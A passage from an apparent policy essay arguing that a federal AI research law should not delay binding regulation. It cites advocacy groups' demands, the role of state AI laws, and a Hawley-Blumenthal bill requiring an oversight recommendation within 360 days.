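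Advocates of binding rules are not asking for research first. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups told Senate leaders that any AI framework must at least include enforceable government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Research funding is not on the list, even though one signatory, FAR.AI, does AI safety research itself. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cites social media as a field where Congress waited and left companies to regulate themselves. Rep. Sara Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). Given what happened on climate after 1990, these groups and legislators have good reason to doubt that Congress would follow a research law with rules.

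State laws limit how much delay a federal research law could cause. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on advanced AI, and none of the three regulatory proposals would override stronger state rules. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft's override of state laws would be a "generational mistake". Attaching a research program to such an override would delay regulation much more than the research program alone.

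Congress could also require research to lead to a policy recommendation. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set up a program to test advanced AI and require a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, based on the results, within 360 days. That is much faster than the acid rain program's ten years, and the climate assessments don't have to recommend a policy. The bill wouldn't force a vote, but its sponsors could add one by requiring each chamber to consider the recommendation by a fixed date, as Congress already does for some trade agreements and military base closures.
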